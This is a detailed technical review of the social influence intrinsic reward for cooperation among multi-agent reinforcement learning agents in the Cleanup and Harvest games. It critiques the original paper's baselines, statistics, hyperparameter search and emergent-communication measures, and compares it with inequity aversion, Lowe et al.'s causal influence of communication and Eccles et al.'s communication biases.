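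Jaques and colleagues also built a simpler game to check that the reward works as intended. In Box Trapped, one agent starts inside a closed box. A second agent can collect apples, which never run out, or open the box with a special action. Plain A3C agents learned never to open it. With the influence reward, the second agent opened the box in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward rose sharply when it did. The game is not a social dilemma, because opening the box takes only a moment and the freed agent does not reduce the supply of apples. The Cleanup and Harvest experiments test whether the reward still helps when cooperation requires agents to give up some of their own reward.

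### The basic experiment

Training in the basic experiment lasted 300 million steps. The networks were small, with one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers of 32 units each and an LSTM of 128 cells.

Influencees in this version see the influencers' actions before choosing their own, which players of the ordinary game cannot do, so they might do better than plain A3C agents even without an influence reward. To separate the two effects, Jaques and colleagues trained a second baseline in which agents see the first movers' actions but get no reward for influence. Seeing the actions helped, but adding the influence reward eventually led to significantly higher collective reward than either baseline in both games. The best settings gradually raised the influence weight to its full value over 140 million steps, almost half of training.

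The full weights were 0.146 in Cleanup and 0.224 in Harvest. Even with weights this small, influence reward can add up, because an agent can earn it on every step, while apples are scarce. The influence groups in Cleanup finished with a score of 190, or 38 per agent. If an influencer there averaged a divergence of only 0.1 from each of four influencees, it would receive 0.146 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 58 in influence reward over a 1,000-step episode. Influence could therefore count for more than apples in an agent's training, so the group would not necessarily collect more apples.

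Jaques and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, using the best settings they had found for it. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, such as the initial weights of its networks, so comparing seeds shows how much of a result is luck. The graphs have 99.5% confidence intervals. By the standard formula, with five runs, these extend 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.2 for the usual 95% interval. If two such 99.5% intervals do not overlap, the choice of seeds is unlikely to explain the difference.

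The width of the intervals is uncertain because Jaques and colleagues computed them within a sliding window of 200 "agent steps", and how they counted observations is unclear from the caption. If each run contributed one average per window, the formula above applies. If they treated all 200 points from each of the five runs as separate observations, the interval would extend only about 0.09 standard deviations either side of the mean. That would greatly overstate the certainty, since neighbouring points on one learning curve are not independent.

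### The experiment with a model of other agents

In the decentralised experiment, all five agents can influence one another, which makes 20 pairs of influencer and influencee. The best basic settings had only four such pairs in Cleanup and six in Harvest. Each agent's policy also receives the other agents' actions from the previous step.

The two baselines are plain A3C and a group of agents that have the same networks as the influence agents and learn to predict one another, but get no reward for influence. Prediction is an auxiliary task for this group, meaning extra training that may improve the parts of the network it shares with the policy. For example, to predict whether a neighbour will turn towards the river, an agent has to represent where the neighbour and the river are, which also helps it choose its own actions.

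Learning to predict raised collective reward above that of plain A3C, and agents that also received the influence reward scored consistently higher. In Cleanup, the agents that only predicted also reached a high score, which Jaques and colleagues take as a sign that modelling other agents itself helps a group cooperate. Part of the decentralised version's success in Cleanup therefore comes from prediction, so comparing it with plain A3C overstates what the influence reward added.

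### The final scores

The final scores below come from Jaques and colleagues, who attribute the inequity aversion scores to Hughes and colleagues. The "Relative to A3C" columns are calculated from these scores.

| Method | Cleanup | Relative to A3C | Harvest | Relative to A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 1.0 | 485 | 1.0 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 3.1 | 750 | 1.5 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 2.1 | 1073 | 2.2 |
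| Influence through messages | 166 | 1.9 | 951 | 2.0 |
| Influence with a model of other agents | 392 | 4.4 | 588 | 1.2 |

According to the caption, the scores cover the last 50 agent steps. These can't be game steps, because five agents that each picked an apple on every step would collect only 250 apples in 50 steps. The scores make sense as totals for a whole episode, averaged over the last 50 points of the learning curve.

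All three influence versions beat plain A3C in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. In Cleanup, only the version with a model of other agents beat inequity aversion, scoring 43% higher. In Harvest, the basic version scored 43% higher than inequity aversion and the message version 27% higher, while the version with a model of other agents scored 22% lower. A designer would therefore have to know in advance which version suits which game. Inequity aversion has a similar drawback, since it needed guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest.

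In the published abstract, Jaques and colleagues describe the reward as "dramatically increasing the learning curves" of the agents. That fits a fourfold gain in Cleanup or a doubling in Harvest, but it is generous for the decentralised version in Harvest, which scored 21% more than plain A3C after longer training. The longer training also complicates comparisons among the influence versions. In Cleanup, the decentralised agents outscored the basic influence agents, but after 500 million steps instead of 300 million.

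The table gives no uncertainty intervals. It also omits two baselines that appear in the graphs, agents that see others' actions and agents that only predict them. Both differ from the influence agents mainly in lacking the influence reward. The table's ratios therefore reflect every change between plain A3C and each influence version, including visible actions, an extra network and a different training length.

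### How fair is the comparison with inequity aversion?

Jaques and colleagues did not train inequity-averse agents alongside their own. They took the scores of 275 and 750 from earlier work, citing Hughes and colleagues, who plot their results as curves and print neither number in their text. The two papers share authors, including Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo, so they probably used the same games and scale. But even small differences in training could affect the scores, and rerunning the inequity-averse agents under identical conditions would have ruled this out.

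The scale is hard to check because Hughes and colleagues define collective return in three ways: as the sum of all agents' rewards, as an average over players, and as the sum divided by the number of steps in the episode. If a group of five agents collects 750 in an episode of 1,000 steps, these definitions give 750, 150 and 0.75. Only the first matches how Jaques and colleagues use the term. Both teams also trained plain A3C agents, whose scores should be similar if the games and the scale are the same, but Hughes and colleagues show theirs only as a curve.

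Jaques and colleagues' table marks the cases in which influence "significantly outperformed" inequity aversion. For inequity aversion, it lists only one number per game, with no measure of how much the results varied from run to run. Comparing the influence runs with a fixed number accounts for chance variation in those runs but not in the inequity aversion runs. Influence led by 27% to 43%, so the conclusion may well hold, but the intervals in the graphs were designed for a different comparison, between methods trained in the same experiment.

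Fines also lower the collective score. In Harvest, they cancelled out much of what inequity-averse groups gained. Hughes and colleagues plotted apple consumption separately from collective return, and also measured sustainability as the average time at which agents collect their rewards, which is later when a group doesn't strip the orchard early in the episode. Jaques and colleagues compare methods on collective reward and equality, but not on apples or fines. One successful fine cancels out the reward from 51 apples, so the collective score doesn't show whether the basic version gained its 323-point lead in Harvest by managing the orchard better and picking more apples, by firing the beam less often, or both.

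Jaques and colleagues say their method has an advantage because agents need not see one another's rewards. But the basic version needs access to the other agents' networks, which reveal more about an agent than its reward does. Only the decentralised version has the advantage of realism, and it beat inequity aversion only in Cleanup.

Hughes and colleagues point out that inequity aversion is easier to scale to large groups and complex games because an agent does not have to model how others behave. The decentralised influence agents do need such a model. But inequity-averse agents react to outcomes instead of predicting them, which Hughes and colleagues describe as a known problem when outcomes depend heavily on chance. They also note that the designer has to decide how many members of the group should be inequity-averse.

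### Choosing the settings

Jaques and colleagues used the same random search to choose the measure of influence and the other settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network. For each method, they reported results for the best-performing combination.

Choosing the combination with the highest measured score tends to overstate its true score. Suppose every combination has a true score of 100, and measured scores vary around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. On average, the best of 10 combinations will score about 131, and the best of 50 about 145. Rerunning the winner with new seeds would remove this bias. Jaques and colleagues do not make clear whether the five seeds in their graphs were new runs or the runs used to choose the winner, and they do not report how many combinations they tried.

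The researchers tried to keep the comparison even by giving the baselines and influence agents the same size of search over the settings they share. But influence agents also have settings that the baselines lack. In the basic experiment, these are the influence weight, the time taken to reach it, the measure used to compare policies and the option of rewarding influencees. Searching over them gives influence agents more ways to fit a particular game and more chances to benefit from luck.

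The search also makes it harder to tell what the influence reward contributed. For the basic experiment, the next table compares the best settings for agents that see others' actions, with and without the influence reward. The entropy bonus is a small extra reward for keeping a policy random, which encourages exploration.

| Setting | Cleanup, no influence reward | Cleanup, influence reward | Harvest, no influence reward | Harvest, influence reward |
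|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 0.00176 | 0.000248 | 0.00184 | 0.00025 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.00126 | 0.00107 | 0.00215 | 0.00107 |
| Final learning rate | 0.000012 | 0.000042 | 0.000013 | 0.000042 |
| Agents that act first | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In both games, the influence agents had about a seventh of the entropy bonus and more than three times the final learning rate. In Cleanup, they also had a different number of first movers, which changed the information passed between agents. Tuning each method separately is a reasonable way to compare their best performance, but measuring how much the influence reward itself adds would require switching it off and leaving everything else unchanged.

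The decentralised experiment in Cleanup comes closer to isolating the effect of the influence reward. The best influence agents and the best agents that only predicted had the same entropy bonus and learning rates. However, the weight on the prediction task was more than ten times as high for the influence agents, and only they trained their model solely on visible neighbours. This is also the experiment in which the agents without the influence reward did well. If the baseline's hyperparameter search included equally high prediction weights, those weights gave no advantage, and the influence reward is the more likely cause of the remaining gap.

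#### Paying the influencees

The best basic setting for Cleanup also rewarded influencees, so all five agents received some reward for influence. This changes what the result is evidence for, because a rewarded influencee has an incentive to react strongly to the influencer's actions, whether or not reacting helps it find apples.

Suppose the influencer moves half the time, and an influencee goes up with probability 0.9 after a move and 0.1 after a stay. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure the search selected for this setting, the influence reward is 0.102. If the influencee becomes more obedient, always going up after a move and never after a stay, the reward about doubles, to 0.216.

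The Cleanup score of 190 is therefore evidence for rewarding both the influencers and the agents they influence, but it does not show that rewarding one influencer would have been enough. The basic version had its best result in Harvest, where its best setting rewarded only the influencers.

#### Results for the five best settings

Jaques and colleagues also plotted results for the five best settings of each method, with five seeds each, to show that the gains do not depend on one lucky setting. The influence agents still had an advantage over the baselines in every experiment when results were averaged over each method's 25 runs.

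With five combinations of settings, a single freak result is an unlikely explanation. But all five were the best the search found, so they don't show how the reward performs with ordinary settings. The best values also vary a good deal. In the decentralised version, the best influence weight was four times as high in Harvest as in Cleanup, and the agents took 226 million steps to reach it, compared with 40 million in Cleanup. The reward would probably need tuning again for a new game, and a plot of all the combinations tried would have shown how often it helps without careful tuning.

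### Runs left out of the Harvest results

In some Harvest runs, one of the five agents never learned to collect apples. The other four could then harvest sustainably with less restraint, and collective reward was very high. Jaques and colleagues call this a spurious solution and excluded every Harvest seed in which it occurred.

Their reason is sound, since a group whose fifth member has failed to learn the game has not solved the dilemma. But the excluded runs had high scores, so dropping them widened the gap between the influence reward and the baselines if the failure was more common among the baselines, and narrowed it if the failure was more common among influence agents. Jaques and colleagues do not report how many runs they dropped from each method, or whether they ran new seeds to replace them. With only five seeds per setting, one or two missing runs could noticeably change an average.

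The influence reward may also have caused some of the failures, because an agent that can earn enough reward from influence has less reason to learn to pick apples. If so, excluding those runs would hide a side effect of the method rather than remove accidents of training. A count of the dropped runs would help to distinguish these two cases.

Jaques and colleagues cite the inequity-aversion paper by Hughes and colleagues as a precedent for the rule, but that paper doesn't describe one. If the inequity-aversion results included runs that the rule would exclude, those runs could have inflated the score of 750, and the influence agents' lead in Harvest would be understated. The rule applied only to Harvest. In Cleanup, an agent that collects no apples may be spending all its time cleaning the river, so the same rule would exclude groups that had divided the work effectively.

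### Weighting the score by equality

As an alternative to relying on total reward alone, Jaques and colleagues weighted it by how evenly the agents shared it. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|e^i - e^j|}{2N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^i}$$

Here N is the number of agents and $e^i$ is agent i's extrinsic reward. The numerator adds up the reward gaps between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice. If everyone earns the same, G is 0. The weighted score is R(1 − G), where R is collective reward. The following values come from applying the formula to five agents.

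| How the agents share the reward | G | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All five earn the same | 0 | 100% |
| One earns nothing, four earn the same | 0.2 | 80% |
| Two earn nothing, three earn the same | 0.4 | 60% |
| One earns everything | 0.8 | 20% |

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler description of the weighted score:

$$R(1-G) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i<j}|e^i - e^j|$$

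With five agents, the weighted score is the total reward minus a fifth of the gap between each pair of agents. If four agents earn 100 each and the other earns nothing, the total is 400 and there are four gaps of 100. A fifth of those gaps is 80, so the weighted score is 400 − 80 = 320.

The influence agents still finished with the highest scores under this measure, above plain A3C and the versions without the influence reward, so extreme inequality cannot explain all of their advantage. However, the measure only mildly penalizes the failure that worried Jaques and colleagues in Harvest. A group with one agent that collects nothing keeps 80% of its score if the others share equally. If having one less competitor raises total reward by more than 25%, that group still outscores a fully equal one. Weighting is a useful second check, but a weak substitute for excluding those runs or reporting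 how many there were.

The formula also fails when rewards are negative. Jaques and colleagues say G ranges from 0 to 1, but one fine takes 50 points from its target, which can leave an agent below zero. If four agents finish with 15 each and the fifth with −50, the group's total is 10 and G is 5.2. The weighted score is then −42, which is hard to interpret as a degree of equality. This is more likely to matter in Cleanup, where plain A3C agents averaged 18 points each, than in Harvest, where they averaged 97.

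Hughes and colleagues also measured equality as 1 − G, but reported it separately from total reward. They argue that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. Their inequity-averse agents would be an especially interesting comparison under the weighted score, because training penalises them for unequal rewards, which also lower the score. However, Jaques and colleagues applied the weighting only to their own influence agents and baselines.

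### Agents trained on the group's reward

If the aim is a high collective score, the most direct approach is to train agents on it. Jaques and colleagues did this as a further comparison, giving agent k the reward

$$r_t^k = e_t^k + \eta \sum_{i \neq k} e_t^i$$

The weight η determines how much an agent values the others' rewards. At 0, the agent is selfish, and at 1, it values another agent's apple as much as its own. Of the values searched from 0 to 2, 0.85 was the best in both games.

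Hughes and colleagues had chosen not to use group reward as a baseline. They wanted to study how cooperation arises among individuals, and an agent trained for the group's benefit already has the motive they were trying to explain. They also objected that the larger the group, the harder it is for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped. In realistic settings, privacy may prevent agents from seeing everyone's rewards. Agents trained this way also adapt to the outcomes of their particular partners, which makes the approach harder to extend to large groups and tasks that mix cooperation with competition.

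Jaques and colleagues report that, despite these problems, the agents earned a higher collective reward in both games. They show this result in a graph of the five best settings but not in the table of final scores. They do not state in the text how large the gain was or which other agents they measured it against, so readers cannot tell from the text how these agents compare with those given each version of the influence reward.

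Rewards in Cleanup were extremely unequal. In every solution with a collective score above 20 that Jaques and colleagues found across their whole search, at least one agent earned zero or less from the game. Plain A3C groups scored 89, well above that threshold.

The reward function helps to explain this. Suppose an agent spends the whole episode cleaning, which lets the others collect 100 apples. It picks none itself and so scores zero in the game, but its training reward is 0.85 × 100 = 85. Leaving the river to pick a few apples would lower that reward if the others then lost more than it gained. The agent has learned the behavior its designer chose to reward, and the group benefits from having a specialist.

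## Did the agents learn to communicate?

Jaques and colleagues report two forms of communication among agents trained with the influence reward. In the basic experiment, one agent's movements showed others whether apples had grown. In the message experiment, agents had a separate channel for sending symbols. The evidence is fairly good that these signals changed other agents' behavior, but weaker that they carried useful information.

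### Signalling by movement

To find out how influence led to higher scores, Jaques and colleagues watched episodes from high-scoring runs. Their main example is a Cleanup episode with a single influencer. While the other agents wander around waiting for apples, the influencer stays still except to fetch an apple.

This habit makes the influencer's movements informative. At one moment of high influence, the influencer heads for an apple that a second agent cannot see, and the second agent's action probabilities change. At another, an agent that has been cleaning the river cannot see whether apples have grown. The influencer can see the whole apple patch and turns away from it, which indicates that there are no apples yet. Jaques and colleagues describe this as a binary code for the presence or absence of apples, and compare it to the waggle dance honeybees use to direct others to food. They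 mention a similar effect in Harvest but do not describe it.

Standing still fits what the influence formula rewards, since a rare action can earn far more than a common one if others react to it. If the influencer kept moving like the others, its movements would reveal much less. However, the comparison with bees is loose, because in this version of the game each influencee receives the influencer's action directly as an input, even when the influencer is out of view, so the action works much like a message.

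The evidence is a case study. Jaques and colleagues interpreted episodes they chose from successful runs, but did not report how many runs developed such a code or how reliably movement predicted apples. Part of the behaviour may also have a simpler explanation than communication, since an agent earns nothing by walking around an empty field and so has reason to move only when it sees an apple.

A proper test would measure how well the influencer's movements predict the presence of apples across all runs, and compare this with runs that had no influence reward. It would also have to show that other agents use the information. The influence calculation partly does this by measuring how the influencee's action probabilities change, but it does not show whether the influencee then goes to the apples and collects more of them.

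Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, ran a fuller test in a different game, where three pursuers chase a faster evader. They compared pursuers that could see one another with pursuers that had the same training but could each see only itself and the evader. The second group still coordinated, because each pursuer learned to approach from its own fixed side. But it failed once the pursuers' speed fell to 80% of the evader's, while pursuers that could see one another still succeeded at 50% of the evader's speed. Being able to react to teammates' positions therefore let the pursuers catch a much faster evader.

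The basic experiment in Cleanup and Harvest includes part of this comparison, because seeing the first movers' actions helped agents even without an influence reward. The open question is how much more informative the influence reward made those actions.

Grupen and colleagues also used mutual information to measure how closely each pursuer's move was related to a teammate's next move. It reached 0.375 bits per step for their best pursuers and at most 0.15 bits for the other methods. But it also rose slightly at low speeds for pursuers programmed to ignore their teammates, an artefact that Grupen and colleagues call "phantom coordination".

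A score of this kind can mislead because it can be high even when neither agent is reacting to the other. Suppose two agents can see the same field, and each moves when there are apples and stays still otherwise. If there are apples half the time and they come and go slowly, the mutual information between one agent's action and the other's next action is close to 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely actions.

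Designers can also reward informative movements directly. In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018) gave an agent extra reward for helping its partner correctly infer its private information. The influence reward, by contrast, depends only on whether the other agent's behaviour changes, so an agent can earn it by either informing or misleading its partner.

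### The message experiment

In the message experiment, every agent chooses an action and a symbol at each step, and all the other agents receive the symbol on the next step. Symbols have no built-in meaning and sending them carries no penalty, which economists call cheap talk. Jaques and colleagues cite a 1982 theory by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which agents communicate less as their interests diverge. They also cite several experiments in which selfish learning agents failed to use such a channel.

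Each agent's network has two outputs, a policy for acting in the game and a policy for choosing which symbol to send. The game policy learns only from extrinsic reward, while the message policy can learn from both extrinsic reward and influence. The influence reward is computed as before, except that the program replaces the symbol the agent sent on the previous step, not the agent's action.

An agent rewarded for influencing others through its actions can do so by getting in another agent's way or fining it, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that such influence need not be cooperative. Rewarding influence through messages avoids this problem because a symbol cannot block or fine anyone. The influence reward also never trains the action policy directly, so an agent has no incentive to give up apples for influence.

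The comparison group had the same network, but its message policy learned only from extrinsic reward. The influence agents learned faster and earned significantly higher collective reward for most of training in both games. Their final scores were about twice those of plain A3C agents, which had no message channel.

Jaques and colleagues published these settings for the best influence agents:

| Setting | Cleanup | Harvest |
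|---|---|---|
| Number of symbols | 9 | 7 |
| Weight on extrinsic reward in the message policy | 0 | 1 |
| Weight on influence in the message policy | 2.752 | 4.825 |

In Cleanup, the message policy worked best when it received no reward from the game. Jaques and colleagues take this as a sign that influence alone can be enough to train a useful message policy. But the result comes from the best settings found by a random search, so it does not show that removing the game's reward would help if everything else stayed the same.

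The message policy also shared an LSTM with the action policy, and training the action policy on extrinsic reward updated that LSTM. The message policy therefore had access to features that the network had already learned for collecting apples.

The shared LSTM also complicates the comparison with the baseline. Training the message policy on influence changes the shared layers, which could help the action policy even if no agent used the symbols. The influence agents also had more incentive to explore, because their entropy bonus for actions was about 12 times the baseline's in both games. Jaques and colleagues do not list a vocabulary size or message entropy bonus for the baseline.

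### Measuring the messages

Higher scores alone do not reveal what the agents were communicating, so Jaques and colleagues also measured the messages. *Speaker consistency* is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an agent's symbols match its own actions. It is high if, for example, the agent always sends one symbol while cleaning the river and never sends it at other times. For an agent with symbols m and actions a, the score is

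$$SC = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{c}\left(1-\frac{H(a \mid m=c)}{H_{\max}}\right)+\operatorname*{mean}_{b}\left(1-\frac{H(m \mid a=b)}{H_{\max}}\right)\right]$$

Here H is entropy, which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, H_max, when all outcomes are equally likely. The published formula sums the terms over all symbols, actions and agents, which could give a total well above 1. The version here averages them to match the range that Jaques and colleagues describe.

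Suppose an agent spends half its time cleaning and half picking, and sends symbol A on 90% of cleaning steps and symbol B on 90% of picking steps. The entropy of a 90–10 split is 0.325 nats, compared with a maximum of 0.693, so the agent's speaker consistency is 1 − 0.325/0.693 = 0.53. In the experiment, the influence agents had higher speaker consistency than the baseline agents.

*Instantaneous coordination* is the mutual information between either the speaker's symbol or the speaker's action and the listener's next action. Jaques and colleagues calculated it for each pair of agents over all steps, then took the highest value. A high score therefore means that at least one pair coordinated, but gives little information about the rest of the group.

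Baseline agents showed almost no coordination through symbols. The influence agents showed a high level, but only when Jaques and colleagues restricted the analysis to steps on which influence was at least average. This restriction accounts for part of the result, because it selects the steps on which the symbol most affected the listener's probabilities. Beyond that, the result shows that the same symbol tended to go with the same response across those steps.

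#### Influence was rare

An agent's influence was above its average on fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues think this is because agents report on their own actions most of the time, but listeners respond only when the information is relevant to them.

Rare symbols could also be the cause, because under the formula they can earn far more influence than common ones, just as rare actions can. If an agent sends one symbol on 1% of steps and another on the rest, its influence may be above average on only that 1%, even though the listener takes every symbol into account. Reporting how often agents used each symbol would help show whether the cause was selective listening or rare symbols.

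Sparse influence also occurs without messages. In the pursuit game, Grupen and colleagues found above-average influence on only 10–15% of steps in most cases. For their best pursuers, the figure rose to nearly 30% when the evader was much faster and the pursuers had to adjust to one another more often.

### Must an influential message be useful?

Jaques and colleagues argue that messages can gain influence only by being useful. Listeners can ignore symbols, and their action policies learn only from extrinsic reward, so a listener should change its action in response to a symbol only if doing so helps it earn more reward.

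The argument holds only for reactions that regularly lose the listener apples. Training will tend to remove those reactions, and the speaker will lose its influence. It has no such tendency when a reaction doesn't affect the listener's reward. Suppose a listener is waiting for apples, and turning left or right makes no difference. It turns left with probability 0.9 after symbol A and 0.1 after symbol B. A speaker that picks between the symbols at random with equal probability earns 0.368 nats of influence per step while telling the listener nothing about the game. The listener's entropy bonus discourages this habit only slightly.

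Agents in Cleanup spend much of their time waiting for apples, so they can often react to a symbol harmlessly. A listener may also react to symbols early in training, before it has learned which reactions are worthwhile. Positive influence therefore shows that a listener is sensitive to a symbol, but not that the symbol is informative.

A message can also be useful to its listener but bad for the group. In Harvest, a symbol that reveals the location of the last apple in a patch helps the listener collect it, but taking that apple stops the patch from growing back. The argument concerns the listener's own reward, so it cannot by itself explain why messages would help a group solve a social dilemma.

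#### The correlation with reward

To test whether listeners benefited, Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 experimental conditions, with different settings and random seeds, in both games. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more individual reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest (p < 0.001 for both).

These results are unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 independent observations, even a correlation of 0.34 would give a p-value of about 0.0005. If these are ordinary linear correlations, variation in influence accounts for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest.

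But the correlation does not show that listening *caused* the higher reward. The conditions had different settings, and a good learning rate could help agents both collect apples and use messages. The two measures would then be correlated even if messages had no effect on how many apples agents collected.

The division of labour in Cleanup could have the same effect. An agent in the field earns more than one that stays at the river, makes more decisions about apples, and has more occasions to change direction when a symbol arrives. An agent's position would then explain both its reward and its responsiveness to symbols.

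An experiment could separate these explanations by replacing some of the trained agents' symbols with ones the speaker would have sent in other situations. If listeners had been getting useful information from the messages, they should then collect fewer apples. The replacements would need to be familiar symbols, because a network can fail on an unfamiliar input, such as a blank message, even if the original messages were useless.

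#### Lying and repeated play

The agents in these experiments train together over many episodes. Jaques and colleagues argue that speakers gain nothing from lying under these conditions, because listeners would learn to ignore them. They add that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

Repeated play limits lying but doesn't rule it out. Suppose following a true report of apples gains the listener one apple, while following a false report wastes time worth half an apple. If 70% of reports are true, following them gains 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 apples on average. The listener benefits from following the reports as long as more than a third are true, so a speaker could make many of its reports false and still influence the listener.

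Whether an agent has a reason to send false messages depends on its reward. In Cleanup, the best message policy received no extrinsic reward, so it had no incentive to send rivals away from apples. In Harvest, the best message policy received extrinsic reward at full weight, so a false message that drew a competitor to an empty patch could earn the agent both influence reward and an extra apple. Jaques and colleagues did not measure how often messages were false.

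Agents can gain even more from lying when their partners change or cannot remember who deceived them. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) models cheap talk and includes a strategy of signalling cooperation and then defecting, whatever the other player has signalled. Sending a signal does not directly change a player's payoff, so the rules of the game do not force anyone to keep a promise.

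### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that speaker consistency can be high even when agents are not communicating. Speaker consistency measures only what the paper calls *positive signalling*, in which an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does. It does not measure *positive listening*, in which a message changes another agent's behaviour.

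Pairs of agents trained on simple payoff tables, where each agent could send a symbol before acting. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When the payoffs changed at random, speaker consistency rose well above the level for random messages, and one agent appeared to announce its next action clearly.

Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training with scrambled messages. Each agent still chose a symbol, but the other agent received a random one, so the chosen symbol could not affect anyone. The table shows the speaker consistency in this setup, which they define as the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own action.

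| Training condition | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal messages | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output not trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made almost no difference to speaker consistency or to the reward the agents earned. Speaker consistency persisted because the network produced messages and actions from the same layers. Those layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions, so the message output tends to send different symbols in those situations, even if its own weights are random. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages and actions separate networks, most of the effect disappeared.

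The same pattern appeared in repeated games where agents remembered the previous five rounds. When each agent had two actions, speaker consistency was 0.169 with normal messages and 0.195 with scrambled ones. Repeated play therefore does not ensure that another agent uses a consistent signal.

This is a serious problem for the speaker consistency result in Cleanup and Harvest, because the agents there also choose symbols and actions from a shared LSTM. The baseline agents had the same design, so the shared LSTM alone does not explain why the influence agents were more consistent. But the two groups had different settings, and a more consistent signal would not show that other agents responded to it.

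#### A causal measure of listening

Instantaneous coordination does measure the listener's response, but Lowe and colleagues point out that it can miss real communication. Suppose one agent always announces its next action truthfully, and the other uses the announcement to choose its best response. If the payoffs are random each round, the best response to the same announcement keeps changing. Averaged over many rounds, the announcement and the response look unrelated, so the score is about zero.

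A symbol meaning "apples nearby" might send one listener left and another right, depending on where they are standing, so the score can be low even when agents use the messages. The baseline agents' near-zero scores in Cleanup and Harvest are therefore weak evidence that they ignored one another's messages. The score can also be too high when two agents react to the same event, as happened in the pursuit game.

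Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the *causal influence of communication* (CIC) and used it to test agents after training. Its one-step form is essentially the influence reward for messages, averaged over the symbols the speaker might send. Jaques and colleagues independently developed the same idea as a training reward.

By this measure, the agents mostly ignored messages in the payoff games. CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of games when each agent had two actions, and in 99.9% when each had eight. The reported minimum is the logarithm of the number of symbols, although it should be zero for mutual information. Average CIC was only 0.022 above the reported minimum with two actions and 0.005 above it with four.

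CIC would be a less independent test for the influence agents, since their message policies had been trained to increase almost the same quantity. A high score would confirm that training had worked, but not that the messages were informative or that the group benefited. Lowe and colleagues recommend using several measures, partly because agents may learn to exploit any one of them. They also recommend comparing the rewards of agents trained from scratch with and without a message channel.

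The message experiment comes close to this recommendation, but its influence agents differ from plain A3C agents in more than the channel. Training another group with the same settings but scrambled messages would give a cleaner comparison. Its speakers could receive the influence reward calculated from the symbols they sent, while listeners received random ones. If this group scored just as well, the gain would have come from changes to the shared network rather than from communication.

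Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, objects that CIC, although it is a causal measure, captures whether agents follow orders but not whether they assess a message and sometimes reject it. CIC would not distinguish a listener that recognises a false report and carries on as before from one that never read it.

### Influence compared with other aids to communication

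Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the influence reward in two tasks where communication is essential. Both tasks are fully cooperative, with the same reward for both agents, so neither agent has a motive to lie. Angeliki Lazaridou co-wrote both this paper and the original influence paper.

Eccles and colleagues wanted to solve a problem at the start of training. If the speaker sends random symbols, the listener has no reason to pay attention. If the listener pays no attention, the speaker has no reason to send anything meaningful. They tried to break this deadlock with two additions to training:

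- A signalling bias encourages the speaker to send different symbols in different situations.
- A listening bias encourages the listener to act differently from how it would act without the messages.

Both biases are meant to get the agents to start using the channel, without specifying what a symbol should mean. The ordinary reward can then favour useful messages.

#### Adding two digits

In the first task, each agent sees a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to name the sum of the two digits. Without communication, the listener can only guess the speaker's digit, so it is right about 10% of the time.

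Eccles and colleagues trained each version 50 times and counted a run as good if its final reward was above 0.2. Neither the version with no bias nor the one that rewarded the speaker for influence produced any good runs. With the listening bias, 88% of runs were good, compared with 98% with the signalling bias and 100% with both.

The speaker was unable to gain any influence over the listener in this task. If the listener ignores every symbol, the speaker's influence reward is zero whatever it sends, so the reward doesn't help the two agents start communicating.

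A deeper problem is that the speaker can gain influence with symbols unrelated to the digit it sees. Suppose the listener has learned to treat ten of the symbols as the digits 0 to 9 and always adds the number it receives to its own. A speaker that picks one of these symbols at random changes the listener's answer just as much as one that reports its digit. The random speaker's influence reward is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, but the listener is right only 10% of the time.

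An honest speaker could earn less influence reward than a random one. If the program averages over symbols from the speaker's own point of view, the honest speaker earns nothing, like an agent whose movements are a perfectly reliable signal, while the random speaker still earns 2.30. The influence reward alone is therefore not enough to connect messages with what the speaker knows, and the task must also contribute.

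#### Treasure Hunt

The second task, Treasure Hunt, lasts 500 steps and has four vertical tunnels, one of which contains treasure. One agent can easily find the treasure but cannot reach it, while the other can reach it but loses time if it has to search every tunnel. Both receive a reward of 1 each time the second agent collects the treasure, which then reappears at the bottom of a random tunnel. The agents can send one of five symbols at each step.

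The NeurIPS 2019 meta-reviewer of the paper strongly encouraged Eccles and colleagues to compare their method with the influence reward in this game, whether or not theirs did better. One reviewer had noted how similar the two approaches were, since one rewards a speaker for influencing a listener and the other rewards a listener for being influenced.

Eccles and colleagues added the comparison to the published paper. They used the centralised version of the influence reward and found no significant improvement over agents with a message channel and no bias. The table gives their results for both tasks. In Treasure Hunt, a good run has a final reward above 13, the highest in 50 runs without communication.

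| Addition to training | Good runs, digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average final reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Influence reward for the speaker | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |
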